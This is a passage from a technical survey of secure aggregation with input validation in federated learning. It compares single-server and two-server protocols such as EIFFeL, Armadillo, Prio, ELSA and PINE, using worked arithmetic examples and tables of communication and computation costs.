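The comparison also depends on how well each system was running. The ACORN paper reports a client time of 35.8 seconds for 131,000 entries on a laptop, but ACORN took 261 seconds for 100,000 entries in the RiseFL tests. With the ACORN paper's figure, RiseFL is only three or four times faster for clients. ACORN is faster on the server, where its paper reports 71 seconds for 500 clients and RiseFL needs 219 seconds for 100. RiseFL also sends about 12 times as much data as ACORN at this size, 3.5 MB against 0.3 MB.

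RiseFL therefore suits clients with good connections and slow processors, and ACORN-detect suits phones on limited data plans. RiseFL has a clearer advantage in memory use, because it can handle a million parameters with 16 GB. In ACORN's tests, the server ran out of memory when checking 16-bit updates of 524,000 entries or more from 500 clients, although the paper notes that the server can split the proofs into smaller batches.

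### Hardness assumptions and newer systems

RoFL, ACORN-detect and RiseFL all use the elliptic curve Curve25519 and rely on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, making it possible to forge proofs and expose old updates. In RoFL and RiseFL, anyone who had kept a client's commitments could then compute the secret exponents and read the update. ACORN-detect's commitments would still hide the update, but its masks would not if clients had agreed on them by Diffie–Hellman.

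zPROBE uses a different kind of proof. The server holds secret numbers K and Δ, and the client holds its value x together with a code M = K + Δx. To pass off another value as x, the client would need to know Δ. Faster computers don't help it to guess Δ, so the codes themselves need no hardness assumption. The masks still depend on key agreement, and only the server can check the proofs.

Lattice cryptography can replace discrete logarithms, and researchers expect it to withstand quantum computers. It relies on the difficulty of recovering a secret from linear equations that contain small random errors. The version in these systems, ring learning with errors, uses polynomials to make the calculations faster. Bell and colleagues found that, without proofs, lattice-based masks took 17 milliseconds for 65,536 entries, compared with 65 milliseconds for ordinary masks. But with proofs, the client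 also had to show that its random errors were small, and generating the proof took 26 seconds instead of 19. They suggested that proofs built on lattices from the start might offer a better trade-off.

*LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) develops such proofs specifically for checking inputs to secure aggregation. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds them into a larger system in which clients prove L∞ and L2 bounds, the correctness of their masking keys and a limit on the angle between their update and a reference. Liu and colleagues report that this has substantially lower overhead than general-purpose systems such as Bulletproofs.

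A server can also check a range without a zero-knowledge proof. In *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen use oblivious transfer, in which a client picks one of two messages and the server doesn't learn which. The client picks a message for each binary digit of an entry, starting with the largest. The messages contain keys that track whether the number so far is below, equal to or above the limit. Only a client whose entries are all within their limits gets the keys it needs to complete its submission. This is secure only if the server prepares the messages honestly, so the version designed for a malicious server uses range proofs instead.

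Recent work has also reduced the time clients spend on discrete-logarithm proofs, at least for small models. Ma and colleagues report that clients in Armadillo, their 2025 system, need 1 to 10 seconds with proofs, depending on the length of the update, and milliseconds without them. They identify the L∞ proof as the current bottleneck. Guo (2026) combines zero-knowledge proofs with a more efficient way to recover the total mask from secret shares, and reports that this takes much less computation and communication than earlier schemes.

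Of RoFL, ACORN-detect and RiseFL, only RiseFL has completed a test on both client and server with model updates of a million parameters. ACORN-detect has handled vectors of about a million entries from 10,000 clients, but every entry was 0 or 1, which makes the proofs less work. Fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B-Chat with LoRA involves about 17 million parameters. If time and data keep growing in proportion to length, each client would need about 22 minutes and 525 MB per round with RiseFL, or 80 minutes and 55 MB with ACORN-detect. Either load would be manageable for a hospital's server but too much for a phone.

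## Finishing the sum when clients cheat

Detecting that a client has cheated is easier than identifying which one, and completing the sum without that client is harder still. The server can identify a client that sends an invalid norm proof. But in RoFL and ACORN-detect, if a client uses a wrong mask, the server can detect only that someone has cheated.

A server that knows which client cheated can't simply leave out that client's update, because the other clients' masks would no longer cancel. If the server catches the cheating early, it can treat that client as a dropout. But the check on the masks comes at the end, after the other clients have released the cheater's private mask. If they then release its masking key too, the server can read its update. That does no harm if the client really cheated, but a dishonest server could falsely accuse an honest client to read its update.

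### One client can stop the training

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that a server that can only abort is open to a denial-of-service attack, because one malformed update is enough to ruin a round. The severity depends on the number of attackers. If 1% of clients are malicious and each spoils every round it joins, 37% of rounds with 100 clients succeed, so 500 successful rounds take about 1,370 attempts. With 1,000 clients per round, only about one round in 23,000 succeeds.

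If 0.01% of clients are malicious, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a realistic upper limit for phones, about 90% of rounds with 1,000 clients still succeed, so aborting the rest is tolerable. Aborting is useless for ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because one malicious hospital would stop the model from ever being trained.

ACORN-detect can also abort when nobody has cheated. Ma and colleagues noticed that the server fixes the list of included clients when their masked updates arrive, but then needs another response from each client to check the masks. If a client loses its connection in between, the check fails and the server gets no sum. With 1,000 clients, each with a 0.1% chance of dropping out at that point, this happens 63% of the time. They fix this by moving the check into a separate exchange and including only the clients that complete it. This adds one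 round of communication, for a total of seven.

### What disruption resistance requires

Ma and colleagues define the stronger goal as follows. Let Z be the set of permitted updates, such as all vectors within a norm bound. If m of the clients are malicious and the server follows the protocol, the output must always be

(sum of the honest clients' updates) + z₁ + … + zₘ

for some z₁, …, zₘ in Z. For example, if two honest clients hold 12 and 7, and inputs from 0 to 50 are allowed, a malicious third client can produce any result from 19 to 69. It can't produce 1,000, and it can't prevent a result. If the server excludes the client altogether, that counts as an input of 0.

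Honest clients that drop out don't count towards the sum. Each protocol also limits how many clients may be malicious. In Armadillo, malicious clients and dropouts together must make up less than a third of the participants.

### EIFFeL: clients check one another

EIFFeL doesn't use masks. Each client splits its whole update into secret shares and distributes them to the other clients, who act as the verifiers. If up to m clients may be malicious, it takes m + 1 shares to reveal anything. After an exchange of keys, a round works like this:

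1. Each client sends every other client a share of its update and a share of a proof that the update meets a public condition. It also posts check values on a public bulletin board, so that recipients can test whether their shares are consistent.
2. Recipients test their shares and flag any client that sent a bad one.
3. The server announces a random number. Each client uses it to condense its share of every proof into a short summary, and the server combines the summaries to decide which updates to accept.
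4. Each client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the server the total. The server reconstructs the sum from these totals.

The proof turns a long calculation into one equation between polynomials. For example, the update (3, 4) has squared length 9 + 16 = 25. The polynomial f(t) = t + 2 equals 3 at t = 1 and 4 at t = 2, so h(t) = f(t)² equals 9 and 16 at those points. The client sends the verifiers secret shares of the coefficients of h. The verifiers can compute shares of f from their shares of the update, and shares of the squared length from their shares of h.

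A client that wanted its update to look shorter would have to share a different h. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two points, so the verifiers test whether f(t)² = h(t) at the random number from step 3. In the experiments, this number came from about 2⁵⁶ possibilities. The same method works for any condition that can be written with additions and multiplications, so EIFFeL is more flexible than systems that check only norms.

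Some verifiers may lie, but the server can use the spare shares to correct for this. In the earlier example, a client split 5 into the shares 8, 0 and 3, which lie on a straight line modulo 11. The next share on that line is 6. If four verifiers report 8, 0, 4 and 6, the line through 8, 0 and 6 fits three of the reports, and no other line fits more than two. The server therefore recovers 5 and identifies the 4 as wrong. For longer lists of reports, it uses the decoding methods of Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in stored or transmitted data.

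A malicious client might also falsely flag an honest one. If more than m clients flag the same sender, at least one of them is honest, so the server excludes the sender. If m or fewer do, they must publish the disputed shares so that anyone can compare them with the check values. Publishing these shares doesn't expose an honest client's update, because only malicious clients would flag that client, and their m shares reveal nothing about the update.

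Ma and colleagues' comparison table lists EIFFeL as completing the sum despite malicious clients, but their discussion of related work puts it among systems that may have to abort. The proof by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues supports the table. Clients abort only if one of them shows, from the public record, that the server excluded a valid update. If the server is honest and fewer than about a third of clients are malicious, an attacker has almost no chance of faking this evidence. However, the server treats clients that withhold their summaries as malicious, so phones that lose their connection count towards that third.

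### ACORN-robust: neighbours commit to the same mask

ACORN-robust keeps the pairwise masks and identifies which clients used them wrongly. Each client shares masks with a few neighbours, as in the 2020 protocol by Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues. The two clients in each pair both send the server a commitment to their shared mask, and these commitments should be identical. In the example where client 3 subtracts 23 instead of the 65 it shares with client 1, an honest client 1 would commit to 65. The server would detect that the commitments differ without learning either number.

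If one of two neighbouring clients cheats and the other is honest, the server can identify the cheat and exclude it. Two malicious neighbours could agree on a false commitment, so Bell and colleagues make clients commit to shares of their random values before learning who their neighbours will be.

Excluding clients leaves masks that no longer cancel, so the server has to collect the secrets needed to remove them. That exchange can expose more inconsistent messages and more cheaters, so the process repeats. The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. For 1,000 clients, Ma and colleagues calculate that the protocol has at least a 90% chance of finishing within 9 rounds of communication if 1% of clients are malicious, 11 if 5% are and 13 if 10% are.

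The server also has to check commitments to secret shares. With 1,000 clients and 40 neighbours each, this takes 1.6 million elliptic-curve operations, or about 40 seconds.

### Armadillo: a short key for a long update

Armadillo has no pairwise masks, so excluding a client leaves nothing to repair. Each client encrypts its update xᵢ with a short random key sᵢ and sends

yᵢ = A sᵢ + eᵢ + Δ xᵢ (mod q)

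where A is a public matrix, eᵢ is small random noise and Δ is a scaling factor that keeps the noise from blurring the update. Adding the encrypted updates gives an encryption of their sum under the sum of the keys.

A toy version uses q = 1,000, Δ = 10, a key consisting of one number and the public column A = (37, 58):

| | Key | Update | Noise | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 12 | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | (465, 705) |
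| Client 2 | 5 | (1, 4) | (−1, 2) | (194, 332) |
| Sum | 17 | (3, 5) | (0, 1) | (659, 37) |

A server that knows the total key, 17, subtracts 17 × (37, 58) = (629, 986) from the last entry and gets (30, 51) modulo 1,000. It rounds these to the nearest ten and divides by ten to get (3, 5). A real key has a few hundred to a thousand entries, however long the update is, so the server only needs a secure way to add up short keys.

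A committee of clients, called decryptors, does this. The protocol has three rounds:

1. Each client sends the server its encrypted update, proofs that it encrypted correctly and stayed within the norm bound, and an encrypted share of its key for every decryptor. It also commits to each share and proves that the shares fit together.
2. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and forwards the remaining shares. Decryptors check them against the commitments and report any that don't match.
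3. The server tells the decryptors whom to leave out. Each decryptor adds up its shares from the remaining clients and sends the total, and the server reconstructs the sum of the keys.

Most clients take part only in round 1. The committee of decryptors grows slowly with the number of clients, but it isn't small. Ma and colleagues use 512 decryptors if 1% of clients are malicious and 832 if 10% are, which is nearly as many decryptors as clients in a training run with 1,000 clients per round.

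### When the decryptors disagree

The reports in round 2 are necessary because decryptors could otherwise add up shares from different clients. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with three clients and three decryptors, where client 3 and decryptor 3 are malicious and any two shares reveal a key. Client 3 sends a valid share to decryptor 1 and an invalid one to decryptor 2. Suppose the keys are 5, 2 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 11:

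| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Share for decryptor 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Share for decryptor 2 | 0 | 10 | Invalid (should be 2) |

Decryptor 1 accepts all three clients and gets 8 + 6 + 7 = 21, or 10 modulo 11. Decryptor 2 leaves out client 3 and gets 0 + 10 = 10. The line through these two totals is flat, so the server gets 10 as the sum of the keys. But the keys of clients 1 and 2 add up to 7, and all three add up to 8. No other group of clients gives 10 either, so the server can't decrypt anything with this number.

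If both decryptors leave out client 3, their totals are 3 and 10. The line through them meets the vertical axis at 7, which is the correct key for clients 1 and 2.

The server therefore needs to check that decryptor 2's complaint about client 3 is genuine, because decryptor 3 could falsely complain about client 1. Decryptor 2 proves its complaint by revealing the decrypted share, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it decrypted the message correctly. The server already has the encrypted message and client 3's commitment, so it can check the proof and confirm that the share doesn't match the commitment. Decryptor 3 can't prove a complaint about an honest client, because that client's correctly decrypted share will match its commitment.

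Decryptor 3 can still send a false total at the end. With only three decryptors, the server couldn't tell which total was wrong. A real committee has enough spare shares for the server to correct the errors, as in EIFFeL.

A malicious client working with the server could use complaints to expose an honest client's shares. It would copy the honest client's encrypted shares and submit them as its own. The shares wouldn't match the copier's commitments, so honest decryptors would complain and reveal them. In a revised version of their paper, Ma and colleagues prevent this by tying each encrypted share to its sender, recipient and training round. Decryptors can then recognise a copied share as invalid and report it without decrypting it.

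### What completing the sum costs

EIFFeL's traffic is so large because each client handles shares of everyone else's full update. Armadillo's traffic in this table is calculated from its message sizes, and the times are for Ma and colleagues' revised version:

| | EIFFeL | ACORN-robust | Armadillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent per client, 100 clients, 10,000 entries | 94 MB | 365 KB | About 460 KB |
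| Sent per client, 1,000 clients, 262,000 entries | 240 GB (extrapolated) | 1.35 MB | About 8.5 MB |
| Rounds of communication, 1,000 clients | 4 | 9–13 | 3 |
| Client computation, 16,000 entries | Not measured | About 9 s | About 15 s |
| Simulated time for a sum, 1,000 clients | Not measured | At least 203–341 s | 37–55 s |

Clients compute for about 1.6 times as long in Armadillo as in ACORN-robust, mainly because they also have to prove that the noise in their encryption is small. But Armadillo saves far more time than this by waiting less for slow phones. If each protocol tolerates 10% dropouts in total, Armadillo can lose 3.3% of clients in each of its three rounds, while ACORN-robust can lose only 1.1% in each of its nine, so the server must wait longer in each ACORN-robust round. In the simulation, it waited 12 seconds per round for Armadillo and 22.5 to 25.5 seconds for ACORN-robust.

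For long updates, ACORN-robust sends much less data than Armadillo because it packs several entries into each number, as ACORN-detect does, while Armadillo uses 32 bytes for every entry. But the amount ACORN-robust sends depends heavily on how many malicious clients it has to withstand. The 1.35 MB figure is for a setting where up to 5% of clients are malicious and up to 5% drop out. If both limits are 33%, Bell and colleagues put the figure at 14 MB, compared with 1.06 MB for ACORN-detect.

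### Which systems protect clients from a malicious server

Disruption resistance assumes an honest server, but clients also want privacy from a dishonest one. The systems differ in what their designers have proved or claimed:

| System | If a client uses wrong masks or shares | Privacy holds against |
|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Server aborts | Malicious server (disputed) |
| ACORN-detect | Server aborts | Malicious server (disputed) |
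| EIFFeL | Server completes the sum | Malicious server |
| ACORN-robust | Server completes the sum | Semi-honest server |
| Armadillo | Server completes the sum | Semi-honest server |

Ma and colleagues dispute the claims for RoFL and ACORN-detect. Cryptographers usually prove privacy by describing a simulator, a hypothetical program that is given only the final sum and produces messages the server can't distinguish from real ones. If such a program exists, the real messages reveal nothing beyond the sum.

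A malicious server makes the simulator's task harder because the server can choose which clients to count as dropouts after seeing their masked updates. The simulator therefore has to send those updates before their required sum is fixed. Suppose it sends 50 on behalf of a client whose input later has to be 12. Many proofs handle this by modelling the function that expands seeds into masks as a programmable random oracle, which is a random table whose entries the simulator can fill in as it goes. The simulator sets the entry for this client's seed to 38, so that removing the mask gives 50 − 38 = 12.

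With input validation, the client has already committed to its mask and proved that it used the mask correctly. If the simulator committed to 45, it can't later change the mask to 38, because a commitment is meant to prevent that. Ma and colleagues conclude that the usual proof doesn't apply to RoFL and ACORN-detect, and they add in the published version of their paper that neither system has a formal proof.

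Bell and colleagues, however, state that they formally prove ACORN-detect secure in the full version of their paper. They consider input validation largely separate from protection against a malicious server. Their simulator follows the one for the 2020 protocol and also relies on the clients' proofs being zero-knowledge.

Ma and colleagues also acknowledge a way around the objection in their revised version. Some commitments have a trapdoor, a secret that would let the simulator change their contents. In the earlier example with g = 2 and h = 3 modulo 23, client 1 committed to 2 with the mask 5 and got 6. Anyone who knows that 3 = 2⁸ modulo 23 can also open that 6 as a commitment to 4 with the mask 2. In a real system nobody knows this exponent, but a proof can assume the simulator knows it. ACORN-detect uses such commitments. RoFL also publishes gʳ, which fixes the mask and therefore the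 entry, so its commitments have no trapdoor and the objection is harder to answer.

Nobody has turned this objection into an attack on either system. Ma and colleagues themselves say that it doesn't rule out secure protocols against a malicious server. In ACORN-robust and Armadillo, by contrast, a malicious server can read an honest client's update. In ACORN-robust, the server accuses the client of cheating and collects the secrets that unmask its update. In Armadillo, the server forwards the client's encrypted shares with false commitments, and the honest decryptors reveal the shares in their complaints. With enough shares, the server can compute the client's key.

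Bell and colleagues think ACORN-robust could be extended to withstand a malicious server but leave this to future work. Ma and colleagues suggest the server could attach evidence to each accusation, which would require more communication.

EIFFeL avoids both problems because clients secret-share their entire updates. There are no expanded masks for a simulator to adjust, and the server never receives the secrets of an excluded client. If the server excludes an honest client, that client can prove the mistake from the bulletin board, and the other clients stop the round. A malicious server can therefore waste a round, but it could also do that by going offline.

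## Splitting the check between two servers

Much of the complexity of single-server protocols comes from masks, which a second server makes unnecessary. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. The servers check and add up the updates together, but neither can read an individual update on its own. Clients have to trust the servers not to collude, because the servers could read every update by pooling their shares.

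*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) developed this approach for collecting statistics from phones, cars and browsers. Most later two-server systems for federated learning build on it.

### Adding up shares

Suppose three clients hold the values 12, 7 and 30, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Each client picks a random number as the share for server A and gives server B its value minus that number.

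| Client | Input | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 85 | 27 |
| 2 | 7 | 40 | 67 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Total (modulo 100) | 49 | 34 | 15 |

The servers publish their totals, 34 and 15, which add up to 49. Server A learns nothing about client 1's input from the share it received, 85, because every possible input is consistent with some share for server B.

If client 3 cheats or drops out before sending anything, the servers add up only the other clients' shares and get 19. Unlike in ACORN-robust, there are no leftover masks to remove. A client can't send inconsistent shares, because any two shares add up to some number. The servers only need to agree on which clients' shares they both received and check that each hidden number is within the permitted range.

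Clients never contact one another, and in most of these systems each client sends one message per round. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SeaFlame* that such a protocol still works when all but two of its clients drop out or are malicious. Armadillo tolerates this in less than a third of its clients.

### Multiplying hidden numbers

The servers can add shares, or multiply them by public numbers, without communicating. But checking a range or a Euclidean norm also involves multiplying hidden numbers by each other. For this the servers use a method due to Beaver, which needs shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. To multiply the hidden numbers y and z, the servers publish y − a and z − b. These reveal nothing, because a and b are random and secret. The product is then

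yz = c + (y − a)b + (z − b)a + (y − a)(z − b)

and each server can compute its share of the right-hand side by itself. For example, if y = 6, z = 7, a = 10, b = 3 and c = 30, the servers publish −4 and 4, and the formula gives 30 − 12 + 40 − 16 = 42.

The servers can use each set of a, b and c only once, and producing these sets between themselves is expensive.

### Prio's proof

In Prio the servers perform only one such multiplication for each client's proof, even if the condition they check involves thousands. EIFFeL, described in the previous section, adapts the same proof to a single server.

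Suppose a client has to show that its number x is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when x(x − 1) = 0. All arithmetic is modulo a prime q.

1. The client picks two random numbers, say 4 and 7. It draws a line f with f(0) = 4 and f(1) = x, and a line g with g(0) = 7 and g(1) = x − 1. It multiplies them to get a polynomial h, so h(1) equals x(x − 1).
2. The client sends the servers shares of 4, 7 and the coefficients of h. The servers already have shares of x, so they can work out shares of f and g.
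3. The servers pick a random number r and use Beaver's method to check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r).
4. They add up their shares of h(1) and accept the client if the result is 0.

A condition with M multiplications needs polynomials that pass through more points, but step 3 still takes only one multiplication.

A client that submits x = 9 gets h(1) = 9 × 8 = 72, so it must send a false h to pass step 4. As in EIFFeL, the test at a random number almost certainly exposes the false h.

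The client also supplies the numbers a, b and c for the multiplication, which saves the servers work but gives the client another way to cheat. It could lower h by 72 everywhere, so that f(r) × g(r) − h(r) is always 72, and then send a c that is wrong by enough to cancel the 72. Prio prevents this by multiplying the difference by r before testing it. The difference becomes 72r, while the error from the false c stays constant, so the two cancel for only one value of r. In general, a cheating client passes with probability at most (2M + 1)/q, which is negligible if q is about 2¹²⁸.

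The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes per client, however long the client's data is. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested Prio on five servers around the world and found it 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no protection. A comparable system with conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower than unprotected collection.

Prio is less suitable for large models because, to prove that an entry lies within a range, the client has to split it into binary digits and send every digit as a full-sized number modulo q. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) puts the resulting traffic at at least 16 times that of sending the shares alone.

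Prio keeps clients' data private if at least one server is honest, but guarantees a correct result only if all of them are. For example, a malicious server can make an honest client fail the check.

### Prio+: limiting entries by the length of their shares

*Prio+* avoids range proofs by having clients split each binary digit separately. To share the number 5, or 101 in binary, a client might give server A the digits 110 and server B the digits 011. Wherever the two shares differ, the hidden digit is 1. A pair of three-digit shares always encodes a number from 0 to 7, so clients cannot submit anything larger if the servers accept only three digits per entry.

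An L∞ bound therefore adds almost no overhead, but it is crude because the limit can only be 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. If honest entries go up to 9, the server has to allow 15.

The servers can't simply add these shares up, since 110 and 011 are 6 and 3 in ordinary numbers, which add up to 9 instead of 5. They first have to convert every digit. If server A holds the bit u and server B holds v, the hidden digit is

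u + v − 2uv

The servers compute shares of the product uv by oblivious transfer. Server A chooses a random number, say 40, and prepares the messages −40 and u − 40. Server B picks the first if v is 0 and the second if v is 1, without server A learning which. Either way, server B's message and server A's 40 add up to uv.

A malicious server A can exploit this step to read the client's data. Suppose it adds 1,000 to the second message. The error affects the final sum only if server B picked that message, so the sum reveals v. Server A already knows u, so it can work out the client's digit. Prio+ therefore protects clients only from servers that follow the protocol.

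### ELSA: clients supply the random numbers

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is a two-server system designed for federated learning. Like Prio+, it uses the length of each entry's shares to limit the entry's size, and it adds an exact L2 bound. The limit on entries also keeps the sum of squares from wrapping around the modulus.

To square a hidden entry z, the servers use shares of a random number a and its square d. They publish e = z − a and compute

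z² = d + 2ez − e²

If z = 4, a = 9 and d = 81, then e = −5 and the result is 81 − 40 − 25 = 16. The servers add up the squares, subtract the square of the bound and reveal only whether the difference is negative, so they learn whether each update passes but not how long it is.

Every entry needs its own random number and the square of that number, and every binary digit needs its own oblivious transfer. The servers would have to communicate a great deal to produce this material themselves. In ELSA, each client produces the material for its own update, which takes little more than picking random numbers.

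Since a malicious client could supply false squares, it has to send twice as many pairs as the servers need. The servers use up half of them to test the other half. Suppose the client sends the pairs (9, 81) and (4, 16). The servers pick a random multiplier, say 3, publish e = 3 × 9 − 4 = 23, and check that

3² × 81 − 16 − 2 × 3 × 23 × 9 + 23² = 0

If the client had sent (9, 82), the result would have been 9 instead of 0. The client could hide this by changing the 16 to 25, but only if it guessed the multiplier in advance. The servers use a similar random test for the oblivious transfers.

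### Catching a server that tampers

Because the client supplies this random material, it can predict every message that two honest servers would exchange while checking its update. ELSA uses these predictions to keep updates private from one malicious server.

1. The client simulates the servers' conversation and sends each server a hash of the messages.
2. The servers carry out the check but don't yet reveal its result.
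3. Each server compares the messages it sent and received with the client's hash. If they match, the servers reveal the result.
4. If they don't match, the honest server stops processing that client's update.

If a malicious server adds 1,000 to a message, the hash no longer matches, and the honest server drops the update before the error reaches the sum.

Knowing the messages in advance doesn't help a client get an oversized update accepted, because the norm calculation uses nothing that must be kept secret from that client, except the random multiplier in the test of the squares. ELSA derives this multiplier from a hash of the client's submission, so the client can compute it only after fixing the submission, and everything still fits into one message.

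The final addition needs no such protection. If a malicious server adds 1,000 to its total, the sum is wrong by 1,000 whatever the clients' data, so the server learns nothing from the change. It could also try to get all but one of the honest clients dropped, so that the sum would expose the remaining client's update. To prevent this, the honest server refuses to release a sum of too few updates.

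Keeping updates private from a malicious server adds 7–25% to the running time and almost nothing to the traffic. But a malicious server can still change the sum or let oversized updates through. A developer has little reason to sabotage its own model, but the second server belongs to someone else, who might.

### How fast ELSA is

Rathee and colleagues compared the time for a whole round of secure aggregation with an L2 bound and 48 clients:

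| Parameters | RoFL | ELSA | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 278 s | 1.9 s | 146 times |
| 273,000 | 2,229 s | 7.3 s | 305 times |
| 818,000 | 4,742 s | 18.1 s | 262 times |

The ELSA paper uses RoFL's published times, which came from similar hardware, because RoFL's code could not be run for the comparison. RoFL's server also checks updates far more slowly than ACORN-detect's, so ELSA's advantage over the best single-server systems is probably much smaller than 305 times.

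ELSA was up to 8 times faster than Prio, but this comparison covered only the crude limit on entries, not the L2 bound. With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, Prio took about 536 seconds in total and ELSA about 69. ELSA's servers also needed a very fast connection, because each sent 12.8 GB in that test, compared with about 10 KB for each of Prio's.

Clients also have to send a lot of data. With 32-bit entries and 100,000 parameters, each ELSA client sent 51.6 MB and each Prio client 59.1 MB, compared with 0.4 MB for an unprotected update of that size. Clients on slow connections can let the servers produce the material for the oblivious transfers. By Rathee and colleagues' formula, this reduces a client's traffic with the L2 check from about 53 MB to 2 MB, but the servers have to do more work.

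SeaFlame keeps ELSA's structure but has clients split whole numbers instead of binary digits, so it needs far fewer oblivious transfers. Tang and colleagues report up to 10.5 times less traffic for each client and 6 times less for each server, but 1.25–1.86 times additional running time. They accepted the longer running time because clients spend so long on training that extra computation matters less than extra traffic.

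### PINE: an exact norm bound with little extra traffic

Rothblum and colleagues, mostly at Apple, found a way to prove an L2 bound without splitting every entry into digits. The client first proves that its sum of squares modulo q is at most B², using a short proof whose length grows with the square root of the number of entries.

On its own, this proof would accept a very long update whose sum of squares had wrapped around modulo q. In the main example, q is about 2⁶⁴ and the bound B is 2¹⁵. A sum of squares that wraps around is at least q, so the update's length is at least about 2³², or roughly 131,000 times the bound. Even a rough test can distinguish such an update from an honest one.

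PINE's test takes the dot product of the update with random vectors whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, much as ACORN-detect does. In the earlier example with q = 101, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 101 and therefore looks like 0. If B is 3, no honest whole-number update can give a dot product larger than 4 in absolute value. The update (10, 1) gives a dot product of at least 9 in absolute value whenever the first entry of the random vector isn't zero.

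A long update can also consist of many small entries instead of one big one. The dot product is then a sum of many small random terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve. Rothblum and colleagues prove that this curve is wide enough for the test to catch the update. The client repeats the test with several random vectors.

The servers can compute shares of each dot product without communicating, because the random vectors are public. The client then needs binary digits only to prove that these few dot products are small. Once this second proof rules out wraparound, the first proof enforces the exact bound, whereas RiseFL's check is approximate.

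| Entries | Shares without a proof | Extra traffic for PINE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 KB | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.8 MB | 3.18% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 MB | 0.49% |
| 10,000,000 | 80 MB | 0.13% |

Earlier methods added over 1,500% at all these sizes. However, PINE's percentages don't include the size of the shares themselves, which take 64 bits per entry even though the entries have only about 15 bits of precision. For the 17 million parameters in fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B-Chat with LoRA, each client would send about 136 MB, compared with the 525 MB estimated for RiseFL and the 55 MB for ACORN-detect. Tang and colleagues add that PINE requires more computation from clients than the systems based on oblivious transfer.

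### Guaranteeing a correct sum

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) also protects the result from a malicious server. It attaches an authentication code to every hidden value, equal to the value multiplied by a secret key that the servers hold in shares. If the key is 7, the code for 30 is 210. To change the 30 to 31, a server would have to raise the code by 7, but it doesn't know the key. The codes add up along with the values, so the honest server can check the final sum and abort if it is wrong. A malicious server can still stop the training, but it can't secretly alter the model.

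AlphaFL also keeps the bound secret, even from the servers, which compute it from the clients' updates and exclude the oversized ones without learning which clients sent them. This prevents a dishonest server from telling malicious clients how large an update they can send without being excluded.

Jiang and colleagues report a running time 25–79% longer than ELSA's, with less communication. These figures are for a version that assumes the malicious server doesn't also control a client. In that version, each client learns the whole key to compute its codes, so one malicious client could pass the key to a malicious server. The assumption is risky because anyone who runs a server could probably enrol a phone as well. Jiang and colleagues also offer a slower version that withstands such collusion.

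| System | What it limits | If one of the two servers is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Prio | Any public condition | Updates stay private, but the sum may be wrong |
| Prio+ | Largest entry, roughly | Updates may leak |
| ELSA, SeaFlame | L2 norm, and largest entry roughly | Updates stay private, but the sum may be wrong |
| PINE | L2 norm | Updates stay private, but the sum may be wrong |
| AlphaFL | L2 norm, and largest entry roughly | Updates stay private, and the honest server detects a wrong sum |

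In *Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), each client hides its update with a single mask and splits the secret behind the mask among several servers. The servers rebuild only the total of the masks. With 4,096 clients and eight servers, Aion ran 564 times faster than Flamingo and sent 98% less data.

Aion checks norms without proofs by limiting masks to a narrow range and measuring the masked updates directly. This seems to sacrifice some privacy compared with drawing masks from the whole range of numbers, which would reveal nothing about the hidden entries. If a mask can only be between 0 and 5 and a server receives a masked entry of 33, the hidden entry must be between 28 and 33.

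### Can clients trust two servers not to collude?

Collusion between the two servers is hard to detect. ELSA's hashes and AlphaFL's codes expose a server that sends false messages, but if both servers follow the protocol and compare their records later, the protocol can't detect it. They could then read every update they had stored, including updates from years earlier. The servers therefore need to belong to organisations chosen so that no single intruder, employee or court order can reach both.

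Rathee and colleagues think this is achievable. They cite Firefox's collection of usage data and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications as real deployments of split trust. They leave the app's developer to set up the two servers, and acknowledge that split trust is in theory a somewhat weaker basis for security than a hard mathematical problem.

Ma and colleagues, who designed Armadillo for a single server, are more sceptical. They consider it "rarely realistic" for one organisation to run several servers and keep them properly isolated from each other. They say that using outside servers adds considerable engineering work and operational risk, and that industrial federated learning has consistently relied on a single server.

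The examples given by Rathee and colleagues answer only part of this objection. They show that separate organisations can run such a service, but both examples collect statistics rather than train models. The second organisation needs far less equipment to add up counters than to exchange gigabytes with its partner in every training round. PINE reduces this difference because its servers exchange little data.

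Single-server protocols also depend on trust. Clients have to assume that enough of the other participants are honest and that the server hasn't invented most of them. A phone's owner can't check this, but can at least find out who runs the second server. For hospitals, an independent body that they all trust could run it. Adding servers makes it less likely that all of them will collude, but each one can also fail or, in Prio, spoil the result.

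### Standards for split-trust aggregation

Engineers from Cloudflare, Mozilla and Divvi Up, a service for collecting statistics privately, began work on a common protocol in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. The work now consists of two documents, both still drafts in mid-2026.

The first, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), describes the cryptography. It specifies Prio3, a faster descendant of Prio, and a method for finding common strings. The Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on cryptography, has agreed on version 22, from August 2026, and intends to publish the document as informational rather than as a formal standard.

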